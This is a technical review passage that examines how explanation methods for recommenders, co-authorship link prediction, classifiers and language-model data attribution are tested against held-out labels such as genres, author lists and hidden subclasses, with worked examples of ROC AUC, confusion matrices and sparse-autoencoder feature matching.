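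*Entropy-based randomisation of rating networks* (2018) found similar groups with a stricter method, including one of films from 1996 and 1997 such as Independence Day and Donnie Brasco. It describes the groups as not based on genre at all and attributes them to characteristics of the films' audiences. One group contains the Alien and Die Hard films with The Good, the Bad and the Ugly. The two studies differ more in their descriptions than in their findings. Viewing patterns in this dataset partly follow genre, but also age group, fame and release date.

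The five worked examples are consistent with this pattern. Dumbo is a family film, a group in which audience and genre coincide, and it has by far the highest score (0.65). The Replacement Killers, a new release, has the lowest (0.18). This difference may reflect how audiences choose films more than how well ExplaiNE explained the two recommendations.

The 2018 study also analysed Amazon customers' music ratings, where nearly every group had a recognisable genre, such as grunge, jazz or West Coast hip hop. ExplaiNE would very likely score higher on those data than on MovieLens without any change to the method. Scores from different datasets therefore cannot rank explanation methods unless every method runs on every dataset with the same embedding.

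The joint test also can't distinguish a faithful method from one that just picks similar films. In CNE the pull of a link grows with distance, so ExplaiNE can rank a comedy that lies well beyond the recommended action film above an action film right beside it. If the comedy has the greater influence on the prediction, a faithful method should choose it, even though this lowers its genre score. A method that always chose the nearest film would score higher on this test despite explaining the model less accurately.

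### Comparisons that would separate the two

Kang and colleagues compared ExplaiNE only with random choices. This is a weak baseline, because almost any sensible rule for finding similar films should beat it, even one that ignores the model. Kang and colleagues could have made four more informative comparisons with the data they had.

The most useful comparison would be with the five films in each user's history that are closest to the recommended film in the embedding. This rule uses the same embedding, recommendation and history as ExplaiNE, so any difference in score must come from how the two methods choose films. Comparing the scores user by user would be best, since a good match is much easier to find in some histories than in others. If the nearest films scored as well as ExplaiNE's, the case for ExplaiNE would have to rest on its faithfulness.

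A simple baseline without the embedding would explain each recommendation by choosing the watched film whose audience is most similar to that of the recommended film. Audience similarity can use the same Jaccard formula as genre similarity, dividing the number of people who rated both films by the number who rated at least one. In the invented film table, suppose the model recommends Alien to Eva, who has watched Halloween, Notting Hill and Love Actually. Ana, Ben and Chloe have watched Alien, and Ana, Chloe and Eva have watched Halloween. Two of these four people have watched both, so the similarity is 0.5. Neither of the comedies shares a viewer with Alien, so the baseline picks Halloween, another horror film. If this baseline matched ExplaiNE on MovieLens, the genre agreement would reflect a pattern in audiences that any method could find in the ratings.

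The other two comparisons would still draw films at random but make the draws more like ExplaiNE's choices. One would match on popularity, replacing each explaining film with a random film from the same history that has a similar number of ratings. Popularity matters because it strongly affects which films have viewers in common. *Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* reports that 58% of all pairs of films share at least one viewer who gave both three stars or more. When the study compared the overlaps with a benchmark that treated all films as equally popular, only the best-known films stood out as connected. Finer groups appeared once the benchmark gave each film and each user their actual number of ratings. The study recommends that any such benchmark at least preserve the popularity of the films being compared.

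Popularity alone could make explaining films match recommended films in genre. If ExplaiNE tends to explain blockbusters with other blockbusters, and blockbusters are more often action films than the rest of a user's history, the genres will match even if the model has learned only which films are famous. CNE's prior already accounts for the number of ratings each film has, which should weaken this effect. But the embedding might still capture a group of users who watch mainly blockbusters, which the prior does not capture.

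Matching on release year would work in the same way, with random films drawn from the same history and about the same year. The MovieLens file that lists the genres also gives each film's release date, so no further data would be needed. New releases are mixed in genre, so an explanation based on newness lowers ExplaiNE's genre score, and draws matched on year would be a fairer baseline and easier to beat. Among old films, the matched draws could be harder to beat. Dumbo dates from 1941, and its three perfect matches date from 1940, 1950 and 1951. If most of the old films in that user's history are Disney cartoons, five films chosen by age alone would score nearly as well as ExplaiNE's.

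## Checking suggested collaborators against shared papers and research areas

In the DBLP co-authorship network, a predicted link is a suggestion that two people write a paper together. ExplaiNE explains the suggestion by naming people the first person has already written with. Kang and colleagues used their own knowledge of the field to judge whether these co-authors work in the suggested collaborator's area. They also tested whether ExplaiNE could recover papers' author lists.

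### Research areas judged by experts

The main example is Eric Xing, general chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019. The model's top suggestion for Xing was Adams Wei Yu. Kang and colleagues describe all five co-authors in the explanation as colleagues or co-authors of Yu who are interested in large-scale optimization and deep learning. NVIDIA's short profile, *Adams Wei Yu*, lists the same two fields for Yu. The paper's supplement adds examples for four more well-known researchers.

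| Author | Suggested collaborator | Explaining co-authors, in ExplaiNE's order | Shared area, according to Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Xing | Adams Wei Yu | Hao Su, Li Fei-Fei, Suvrit Sra, Fan Li, Wei Dai | Large-scale optimization, deep learning |
| Kamalika Chaudhuri | Matus Telgarsky | Animashree Anandkumar, Chicheng Zhang, Yoav Freund, Sanjoy Dasgupta, Sham Kakade | Deep learning |
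| Ruslan Salakhutdinov | Rich Zemel | Ryan Adams, Jimmy Ba, Kevin Swersky, Kyunghyun Cho, Ryan Kiros | Deep learning |
| Yann LeCun | Tomas Mikolov | Andrew Caplin, Sumit Chopra, Ido Kanter, Clement Farabet, Wojciech Zaremba | Deep learning |
| Michael Jordan | Christos Faloutsos | Pinar Duygulu, Deepayan Chakrabarti, Jennifer Dy, Richard Karp, Stephen Tu | Data mining, database systems |

Neither CNE nor ExplaiNE had access to an expert's knowledge of who works on what, so that knowledge is held-out metadata. It can also be much more detailed than a list of 19 genres. But Kang and colleagues did not label each author's research area and score the matches, so this check has no agreement score or comparison with chance.

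They also didn't fix the areas in advance, so they could pick whatever description fitted best. Fei-Fei's field is computer vision, and she fits "large-scale optimization" mainly through one paper with Yu. Freund, who co-invented the boosting algorithm AdaBoost, is an odd choice to represent deep learning. The top explanation for Mikolov is Caplin, an economist whose work with LeCun was about house prices.

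A broad label is also easy to match by chance. Most of LeCun's co-authors in a machine-learning network have some interest in deep learning, so five random ones would probably have fitted the label about as well. The Jordan example is more informative because Jordan works mainly on statistics and machine learning, so randomly chosen co-authors of his would be less likely to share Faloutsos's interest in data mining and databases. Chakrabarti, the second explanation, was Faloutsos's doctoral student, but Karp, the fourth, works on the theory of algorithms.

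Part of the judgement about Yu also repeats the training data. Yu wrote *Efficient Euclidean Projections onto the Intersection of Norm Balls* (Su, Yu and Fei-Fei) for ICML in 2012, and dblp's *BibTeX records* for Yu list a 2014 paper with Sra at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Xing wrote *Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) with Su and Fei-Fei, and *Parallel and Distributed Block-Coordinate Frank-Wolfe Algorithms* (Wang, Sadhanala and colleagues, 2016) with Sra. All four papers appeared at conferences that the network covers, so the top three explanations, Su, Fei-Fei and Sra, should have had links to both Xing and Yu during training. Their co-authorship with Yu is therefore not outside evidence. Li and Dai are more independent cases, since Yu's records list no paper with either.

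The Salakhutdinov example contains an error in the data. The model's second suggestion for him was "Ruslan Salakhudinov", his own name with a letter missing. That spelling appears in the ICML proceedings for a 2015 image-captioning paper, whose authors also include Zemel, Ba, Cho and Kiros. The top suggestion was therefore someone Salakhutdinov had already written with, and three of the five explanations were other co-authors on that paper. The model had in effect found a link missing from the data, which is a success of a kind, but it had not suggested a new collaboration.

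A fairer version of this check would mix the five co-authors ExplaiNE picked with five random ones and ask an expert which of the ten share a research area with the suggested collaborator, without revealing which names came from ExplaiNE. The fraction of ExplaiNE's picks that the expert accepted would be the agreement score, and the fraction of random co-authors accepted would estimate the agreement expected by chance.

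### Recovering the authors of a joint paper

The author-list check needs no judgement about research areas, but it tests explanations of existing links rather than predicted ones, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this is not what ExplaiNE is for. They took an author i and a co-author j who had written only one paper with i. They assumed that another author of that paper, k, might have introduced the two, so a good explanation of the link between i and j should name k.

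ExplaiNE ranks all of i's other co-authors as explanations of the link between i and j. The top r names are the guesses at who else wrote i and j's joint paper. Suppose i has ten co-authors besides j and the joint paper has four authors, so two of the ten are right answers. If ExplaiNE ranks those two first and fourth, the top three names include one right answer and the top four include both.

| r | Right names included | Wrong names included | Right names missed | Wrong names left out | Share of right names included | Share of wrong names included |
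|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The four counts in each row form a confusion matrix. Plotting the share of right names against the share of wrong names for every r gives a ROC curve. The curve for a perfect ranking goes straight up the left side and then right, while the curves for random rankings follow the diagonal on average. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right name ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. In the example, the name in first place ranks above all eight wrong names and the name in fourth place ranks above six, so the area is 14/16, or 0.875.

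For the same five researchers as before, Kang and colleagues added up the confusion matrices for all of i's one-time co-authors, separately for papers with three, four and five authors. The separation matters because a three-author paper has only one right answer for each j, while a five-author paper has three.

| Author | Papers with 3 authors | Papers with 4 authors | Papers with 5 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
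| Xing | 14 | 13 | 3 |
| Chaudhuri | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Salakhutdinov | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| LeCun | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Jordan | 26 | 17 | 9 |

They compared ExplaiNE's curves with those of a random ranking and called the explanations "remarkably effective at this task". But they published only the curves, not the areas under them, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The samples are very small. Chaudhuri's two three-author papers have at most four one-time co-authors, each with a single right answer, so one lucky ranking raises the share of right names by at least 25 percentage points. Kang and colleagues note that even the random curves are not always close to the diagonal. Using many random rankings for each author, instead of one, would have shown how much a curve can vary by chance.

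The five researchers are also unusually prolific. Most authors in the network have only a few co-authors, and for many of them the task is trivial. If someone's only paper has three authors, each of their two co-authors is the only possible explanation for the other. Prolific authors make the test harder and more meaningful, but Kang and colleagues could have included many more of them. At 0.02 seconds per explanation, explaining all 66,597 links from both ends would take about 45 minutes.

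### Every three-author paper is a triangle

A more serious problem is that the network links every pair of coauthors on a paper, so the 2012 paper by Su, Yu and Fei-Fei produced three links.

```
            Su (k)
           /      \
          /        \
  Fei-Fei (i) ---- Yu (j)
```

Suppose the task is to name who else wrote the paper that Fei-Fei and Yu have in common. The right answer is Su, whose links to both of them are already in the training data. The same is true of every paper in the test, because each of the other authors is linked to both i and j.

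A simple rule could exploit this without any embedding. It gives each of i's co-authors a score of 1 if they have also written with j, and 0 if they haven't. Every right answer scores 1. A wrong answer scores 1 only if that person wrote with j on some other paper. Let f be the share of wrong answers for which this is true. A right answer then beats a share 1 − f of the wrong ones and ties with the rest, so if a tie counts as half, the area under the ROC curve for one j is

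(1 − f) + f/2 = 1 − f/2

If i has 60 co-authors who were not on the joint paper, and j has written with three of them on other papers, f is 0.05 and the area is 0.975. If the joint paper is j's only paper in the network, f is zero and the rule makes no mistakes.

ExplaiNE has the same advantage. During training, the link between k and j pulls their points together, and ExplaiNE favours co-authors who lie in j's direction as seen from i. Its success shows that the 32 numbers representing each author preserve information about the links, and that ExplaiNE can recover it. Kang and colleagues did not compare ExplaiNE with counting common neighbours, so the result does not show that it finds anything counting would miss.

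The author lists are only partly held out, because the network includes a link between every pair of authors on a paper. It leaves out which links came from the same paper, so one paper by three people produces the same triangle as three two-author papers, one for each pair.

Kim and Diesner (2017), in *Over-time measurement of triadic closure in coauthorship networks*, examined how much this way of building a network affects its structure. They used 231,161 papers from computer science journals, also from DBLP. By the usual measure, two authors who shared a co-author were linked to each other in 42.9% of cases. The figure was 15.2% with a measure that excludes triangles created by a single paper. The gap suggests that such triangles are very common, though it is not an exact count of them because the two measures also treat repeated collaborations differently.

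One way to make the test harder is to keep the network as it is but limit the wrong answers to researchers who have also written with j. All the candidates are then common neighbours of i and j, so the simple rule does no better than chance, and ExplaiNE would have to pick out the joint paper's authors by some other pattern in the embedding. Many links have no such wrong answers, so this version would need far more than five researchers.

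The other option is to remove the tested papers before building the network and train the model once on what remains. The link between i and j would then be missing, as it is in a real prediction. This works only where i and k have written another paper together, because otherwise k is no longer among i's co-authors and ExplaiNE can't return k.

### Whether co-authors introduce each other

Even a fully held-out author list would be imperfect ground truth, because it does not record who introduced whom. Kang and colleagues write that their premise will "of course not always be true". They assume that such introductions are common enough for the test to work, but did not measure how common they are.

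The scoring also counts more introductions than can have happened. Suppose j and k each wrote only one paper with i, and it was the same three-author paper. The test then treats k as the right explanation for i's link to j, and j as the right explanation for i's link to k. But j and k can't each have introduced the other to i. When a link joins two people who wrote a five-author paper together, the test counts the other three as right answers, although one introduction would have been enough.

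Kim and Diesner provide some evidence on whether mutual contacts bring researchers together. They looked for pairs of authors who had shared a co-author during a five-year period but had not yet written together. Only 3.1% of these pairs in DBLP published a joint paper in the following year, counting only authors active in both periods. The rate rose with the number of shared co-authors, to about 10% for five and 20% for ten, as one would expect if mutual contacts do bring people together.

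But when such a pair did write together, the shared co-author was also an author of the new paper less than half the time. So whoever introduced them may often be missing from the author list, and the test would then mark an explanation wrong for naming that person. These figures don't show how often the premise holds for the papers Kang and colleagues used, since k could have known both i and j, for example as a supervisor or fellow student, without having published with either of them before.

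## Testing similar-example explanations with hidden subclasses

Kang and colleagues had to use the labels that came with their data, and they could not know whether genre affected the model's predictions. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, devised a more controlled check for classifiers, in which the researchers themselves hide the labels. They take a dataset with known classes, randomly merge the classes into two, and train a classifier on the merged labels. Each explanation is a training example given as the reason for a prediction, and it passes if it comes from the same original class as the input. The original classes are the held-out metadata, as genres are in the MovieLens test.

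CIFAR10, for example, contains small photographs in ten classes, which can be merged into two. One merged class might contain cats, trucks, ships, frogs and horses, and the other the remaining five. When the classifier correctly puts a photograph of a cat in the first merged class, an explanation passes if it shows another cat and fails if it shows a truck.

Cats and trucks share little that would distinguish them both from the other group, so a classifier probably has to learn what each looks like. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024), which reuses the test for its own explanation method, states this as an assumption. If it holds, the hidden labels matter to the model's task, but we can't assume that genres do.

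### Ways of choosing a similar example

Hanawa and colleagues compared 14 methods that score each training example's relevance to the input and select the highest-scoring example. The simplest, raw-input distance, compares the inputs directly, for example by comparing the pixels of two images, without using the model. Others compare the numbers in the model's hidden layers.

A third group uses gradients. The gradient of an example describes how the model's error on that example would change if each parameter changed slightly. The dot product of two gradients estimates how much a small training step on one example would reduce the error on the other. Gradient cosine divides this by the gradients' lengths, so it compares only their directions. Influence functions estimate how much the error on the input would rise if the model had been trained without the training example. Their formula places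 an inverted Hessian between the two gradients, much as ExplaiNE's formula places one between two arrows in the embedding.

### The three tests

In the identical class test, the classifier trains on the original classes, with no hidden labels, and the training example given as the explanation must belong to the class that the model predicted. A method that fails the test gives explanations such as "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog".

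The identical subclass test, which uses merged classes, counts only inputs that the model classifies correctly, because the wrong merged class contains no training examples of the input's subclass. For both tests, the agreement score is the share of inputs that pass.

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the model randomization test in 2018 for heat maps that highlight the important parts of an image. To run it, Hanawa and colleagues rank all the training examples by relevance to an input, first with the trained model and then with a copy that has random weights. They compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the ranking hardly changes, the method depends little on what the model has learned.

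Hanawa and colleagues treat the randomization test as a test of faithfulness and the other two as tests of plausibility. They call all three minimal requirements, so failing one counts against a method, but passing does not prove the method sound. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise describes randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that assigned new random scores on each run would pass the randomization test, since its two rankings would be unrelated.

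### Hidden labels can favour a method that ignores the model

The experiments covered 13 combinations of dataset and model, using two image datasets, two text datasets and two tables of measurements. Hanawa and colleagues repeated each test ten times with 500 inputs. The table gives average pass rates for seven of the methods. Relative influence is a version of influence functions that uses a cosine.

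| Method | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Raw-input distance | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
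| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Raw-input distance gives the same explanations for an excellent classifier, a useless one and one trained on different labels, so its correlation in the randomization test is 1 by construction. But its score on the subclass test is more than twice that of influence functions, and it outperformed them in 11 of the 12 combinations where Hanawa and colleagues ran both. Anyone who chose between these two methods by hidden labels alone would choose raw-input distance, even though it cannot explain the model.

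This shows that agreement with hidden labels and dependence on the model are separate properties, and that a high score on one is not evidence of the other. It doesn't show that influence functions are faithful, because the randomization test is easy to pass.

The averages also make gradient cosine look slightly better than it should in comparison with the hidden-layer methods. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the averages for those methods include only the seven neural networks, while the average for gradient cosine includes all 13 combinations. On the seven networks alone, gradient cosine averages 0.72, just below the 0.74 for the cosine of all hidden layers. The cosine of all hidden layers therefore has the best subclass score for neural networks among the seven methods in the table, although it failed the randomization test.

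That failure was less clear-cut than the failure of raw-input distance. The correlation was 0.78 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.77 on one of the tables, but below 0.3 on every other dataset. Hanawa and colleagues failed this method because its correlation exceeded 0.7 on some datasets, but they passed distance in the last hidden layer, which had a correlation of 0.62 on one table.

A moderate correlation isn't necessarily a fault. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed the influence of training examples on models with random weights. For three of the four methods they tried, the scores still predicted better than chance how trained models would respond to changes in their training data. Some of an example's influence evidently depends on the data and the model's architecture, so a faithful method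 could give correlated rankings before and after training.

### Easy and hard datasets

Yolcu and colleagues give a chance baseline for these tests, the pass rate of a method that picks training examples at random. With ten equally common subclasses, that rate is one in ten. A stricter baseline would pick only from the correct merged class, which would raise the rate to one in five if each merged class had five subclasses.

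On MNIST, raw-input distance scored 0.93 for a neural network, because two handwritten sevens usually have similar pixels. That left little room for methods that use the model to do better, and gradient cosine scored 0.97. On CIFAR10, where two photographs of cats may share few pixels, raw-input distance scored 0.29 for a network of the same design and gradient cosine scored 0.43. Influence functions scored 0.06, no better than random choice.

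Hanawa and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which the ten most relevant training examples must all come from the right subclass. Gradient cosine passed 86% of the time on MNIST and 1% of the time on CIFAR10. A user shown ten training images to explain a CIFAR10 prediction would therefore almost always see at least one from the wrong subclass.

### Why influence functions name the same few examples

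Hanawa and colleagues traced the poor performance of influence functions and gradient dot products to the length of the gradients. A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose one training example's gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the input's gradient, and another's has length 30 and a cosine of 0.05. Ignoring the length of the input's gradient, which is the same for both, the scores are 0.9 and 1.5. The second example ranks higher even though its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the input's.

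More generally, write φ for the vector that a method assigns to an example. Training example j is certain to beat example i whenever

‖φ(i)‖ < ‖φ(j)‖ · cos(φ(test), φ(j))

because a cosine is never more than 1, so i cannot score higher than its length allows. Very few CIFAR10 training images had such long gradients, but the dot-product methods chose those images again and again, whatever the class of the input.

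The same thing happened with news headlines. Influence functions explained the classification of "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" with a sports story about a Greek judoka who died after a fall from a balcony. They gave the same story for a headline about IBM hiring workers. Gradient cosine and a plain comparison of the words in the headlines both explained the first headline with a poll that put Bush two points ahead of Kerry.

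Dividing out the length raised the average subclass score from 0.403 to 0.753 for gradient dot products and from 0.309 to 0.659 for influence functions. Hanawa and colleagues describe this as repairing the methods, but it also changes what the methods measure. Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a training example, and an unusual example may actually affect many predictions. Naming the judoka story twice is implausible, but it could still accurately reflect what shaped the model. The subclass test can't distinguish an accurate but implausible result from a bad estimate.

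### How little gradient cosine may need from the model

Hanawa and colleagues explain the success of gradient cosine by working out its formula for logistic regression, the simplest classifier in the study. For inputs x and x′ it is

cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

where r is the model's error on an example, meaning its predicted probabilities minus 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first factor is never negative for two examples with the same label and can be negative for examples with different labels. This largely explains the near-perfect score on the identical class test, in which the method has access to the very labels that decide whether it passes.

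The formula has a further consequence for the subclass test, where there are only two classes. If the model gives class A a probability of 0.7, the error is (−0.3, 0.3) for an example labelled A and (0.7, −0.7) for one labelled B. Any two such errors point in exactly the same direction or in opposite directions, so the first factor is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. What remains is the cosine of the raw inputs, with its sign reversed for training examples that have the other label. (A constant term in the model adds a fixed entry to every input but changes nothing else.)

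The trained weights no longer appear in the formula, so the model contributes only its predicted label for the input. Because the test keeps only correct predictions, that label is always the true merged label. For the six logistic regressions, gradient cosine averages 0.79 on the subclass test, compared with 0.70 for raw-input cosine. The improvement comes from knowing the merged labels, and a lookup using those labels could score nearly as well without the trained model.

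Gradient cosine could pass a randomization test on such a model. A two-class model with random weights predicts the wrong label for about half the inputs. If the formula uses the predicted label, each wrong prediction reverses the entire ranking, and the correlations of 1 and −1 average to about zero.

The derivation does not apply to neural networks, whose gradients also depend on the hidden layers. Hanawa and colleagues found that the error factor alone scored about at chance on the subclass test for a CIFAR10 network, and they suspect that the entire gradient is needed. But what the model has learned can't explain all of gradient cosine's average advantage over raw-input distance.

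### The case for requiring the same subclass

Hanawa and colleagues accept that some users would consider a frog a good reason for calling a cat an animal, because both have eyes, for instance. They argue, however, that users group things in different ways, so only an example from the same subclass will seem sensible to all of them. Assigning the classes to groups at random serves a similar purpose, since a fixed taxonomy such as animals and vehicles would give an advantage to methods that happened to suit it.

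Hanawa and colleagues also argue that implausible explanations do harm even when the predictions are right. Research on "algorithm aversion" has found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and they expect users to see an implausible explanation as a mistake. That expectation is an inference, because their study had no human participants.

Another objection is that the classifier may not distinguish the subclasses. Hanawa and colleagues concede that "any explanation will fail the test" if the model ignores them, but this is true only of explanations that depend on the model. Raw-input distance would still match sevens with sevens even if the classifier kept no information about the difference between a seven and a four.

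Hanawa and colleagues plotted the hidden layers of each network in two dimensions to check whether the classifiers recognised the subclasses. They used UMAP, a method designed to keep similar points together. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST and for TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. For CIFAR10 and the news headlines, the clusters had no definite boundaries. They conclude that the models capture subclasses, though perhaps imperfectly.

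The plots are weak evidence because they combine all the hidden layers, and the early ones may just pass on similarities already in the input. The scores for the last hidden layer are more informative because that layer feeds directly into the decision. On MNIST, distance in the last layer scored 0.89, slightly less than the 0.93 for raw pixels, so training on merged labels had added no subclass information that this measure could detect. On the news headlines, the last layer scored 0.53, compared with 0.40 for the raw input, which suggests that the network had learned something about the hidden categories.

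For CIFAR10, Hanawa and colleagues first trained the models on all the training images and then on a sample of 5,000, because accuracy fell sharply without the first stage. They do not specify whether the first stage used merged labels. If it used the ten original classes, the hidden labels leaked into the model, and the test would overstate how well a classifier learns subclasses on its own.

Models trained without labels avoid this kind of leakage. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (2022) checks whether the training examples that an explanation method selects for such a model are related to the test example. It notes that a good result also validates the model, since training used no labels. The check therefore tests the model and the explanation method together, as with ExplaiNE and its embedding.

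### Tracing what language models write to their training data

Similar tests are now common for language models, where researchers want to know which training texts led to a given output. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, found the same split between agreement with labels and dependence on the model. For 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the sources of a model's answers. The dataset labels the sentences that state each fact.

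They compared BM25, a search formula that matches words and doesn't use the model, with TrackStar, their refined version of gradient cosine. To measure influence separately, they gave the model one extra training step on a retrieved sentence and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose. The label score below is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, so a method that always ranks such a sentence first scores 1.

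| Source of the sentences | Agreement with labels | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | correct by definition | 0.52% |

BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, but TrackStar's sentences had more than twice the effect on the model. Even the labelled sentences had less effect than TrackStar's, so a method that matched the labels perfectly would not have found the most influential texts. Many of TrackStar's choices mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, or supported a general guess, such as a link between a first name and a nationality. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's agreement with the labels improved as models grew and trained for longer, so the two standards may partly converge.

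In a basic version of their method, dividing out gradient length raised agreement with the labels from 0.064 to 0.266 and the effect on the model from 0.35% to 0.65%. This suggests that it does more than make explanations look better, and that very long gradients were mostly noise, at least in this setting.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured methods that detect shared words. Their benchmark, *DATE-LM*, therefore includes a version paraphrased to break that overlap. In another test, methods must find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. The methods did much worse when the harmless data included polite refusals of unsafe requests, which superficially resemble the unsafe examples. In some applications, simple alternatives that do not trace influence, such as a language model used as a classifier, matched or beat the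 data-tracing methods.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) challenge gradient cosine more directly in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They tested whether similar gradients are a sign that two examples need the same skill, as some researchers had thought. Tasks usually have their own answer formats, so a method that recognised only the format would seem to recognise the task. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats. After a correction for noise, the average cosine was about 0.4 for different tasks with the same type of format, and about zero for the same task with different types.

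Kim and colleagues also examined the data that LESS, a method based on gradient cosine, had selected for training a model on a multiple-choice exam. Examples whose answer was a single letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the full pool. The researchers acknowledge that training data in the right format often improves a model's results. Gradient similarity may therefore identify which examples help, even though it is wrong to interpret that similarity as a shared skill.

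Two methods with similar scores on a label test may choose quite different examples. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) criticize earlier comparisons, including the one by Hanawa and colleagues, for reporting only average performance, which can hide such differences. They compared the rankings of 12 methods directly, using seven language models and five tasks. The correlation between gradient-based rankings and those based on text embeddings was negligible. So the similar subclass scores of relative influence (0.659) and raw-input distance (0.644) are not evidence that the two methods offer the same explanations.

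Some recent work replaces the labels with ratings from a language model. In *LoRIF* (2026), a language model rates how relevant the top training example is to each of 1,000 queries, on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper's method averaged 3.04 on a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 2.49 for an earlier method. The paper presents these ratings as a measure of whether the examples are useful to inspect, and reports the effects of retraining and of additional training steps separately.

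## Matching a recommender's internal features to genres

Genre labels can also test explanations that refer to a model's internal features instead of past films. Several studies have extracted such features from recommenders with sparse autoencoders, and some used genres to check what the features stand for.

### Training a sparse autoencoder on a recommender

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) made one of the most detailed comparisons of a recommender's internal features with genres. Their main recommender, GPTRec, takes the films a user has rated, in order, and predicts the next one. It is a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, and after each film it represents the history so far with 64 numbers, called neurons. They trained it on MovieLens-20M without titles, genres or any other description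 of the films.

They then ran other users' histories through the finished recommender and recorded the 64 neurons at the output of the first of its three layers. With x for these 64 values, the autoencoder computes a list of features h and uses it to reconstruct x:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Here h has 2,048 entries. Each column of W′ belongs to one feature and is the arrow, in the 64-dimensional space, that the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

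‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ h_j

where the sum runs over all the features. The squared term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the term with λ penalises activity, which keeps most features at zero.

Klenitskiy and colleagues set λ to 0.1. The reconstruction then captures 96% of the variance in the neurons, and the recommender loses little accuracy when it runs on reconstructed values (NDCG@10, a score for the top ten recommendations, falls from 0.100 to 0.098). On average, only 102 of the 2,048 features (5%) are active at a time, but that is still more than the 64 numbers they describe, so listing them all would make a poor explanation. With λ at 0.3, only about nine are active, but the variance captured drops to 68%.

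### Scoring the match between a feature and a genre

Suppose one feature has these activations on the five films from the invented viewing table.

| Film | Horror label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1 | 4 |
| The Thing | 1 | 3 |
| Halloween | 1 | 0 |
| Notting Hill | 0 | 1 |
| Love Actually | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between the label and the activation measures how closely the two rise and fall together. It is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 for none. In this example it is 0.55.

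ROC AUC is the area under the ROC curve, as in the author-list check, with horror films as the right answers and activation as the ranking. Alien and The Thing each rank above both comedies, while Halloween ranks below Notting Hill and ties with Love Actually. With the tie counted as half, the horror film ranks higher in 4.5 of the six horror-comedy pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

Sensitivity is the share of horror films on which the feature is active at all, here two out of three. It doesn't count false alarms, so a feature that was active on every film would score 1.

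Top-K purity is the share of the K most strongly activating films that have the label. The purity is 1 for the top two films and 0.67 for the top three. It doesn't measure how many films with the label the feature misses. A feature that responded to 50 horror films and no others would have a top-50 purity of 1 even if the catalogue held a thousand horror films.

### Horror, anime and Star Wars

For each genre, Klenitskiy and colleagues chose the feature with the highest correlation to it. They counted viewings, so popular films carry more weight than obscure ones. The table shows seven of the 19 genres.

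| Genre | Correlation | ROC AUC | Sensitivity | Share of viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horror | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 7% |
| Sci-Fi | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 18% |
| Animation | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 8% |
| Western | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.5% |
| Action | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 31% |
| Drama | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.37 | 47% |
| Crime | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 20% |

The mean correlation over all 19 genres was 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the original neurons. Correlations were lowest for broad genres. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that action, drama and adventure films appear too often and in too many contexts for one feature to cover them. Some genres also share the same best feature, as Animation does with Children and Thriller does with Mystery.

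Even a high score leaves room for many false alarms. Let s be the share of horror viewings on which the feature is active, and f the share of other viewings on which it is active. If the horror film wins at least half of the pairs in which both activations are positive, the AUC is at least (1 + s − f)/2, and so

f ≥ 1 + s − 2 × AUC

For Horror, this means f is at least 4.7%. Because 93% of viewings are not of horror films, horror films make up at most 57% of the viewings that activate the horror feature. For Western, the limit is 14%. The correlations can still be fairly high because the strongest activations fall mostly on films of the matching genre. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that activation above some threshold usually indicates the genre, but the threshold differs from feature to feature. An explanation should therefore give a feature's activation strength as well as its name.

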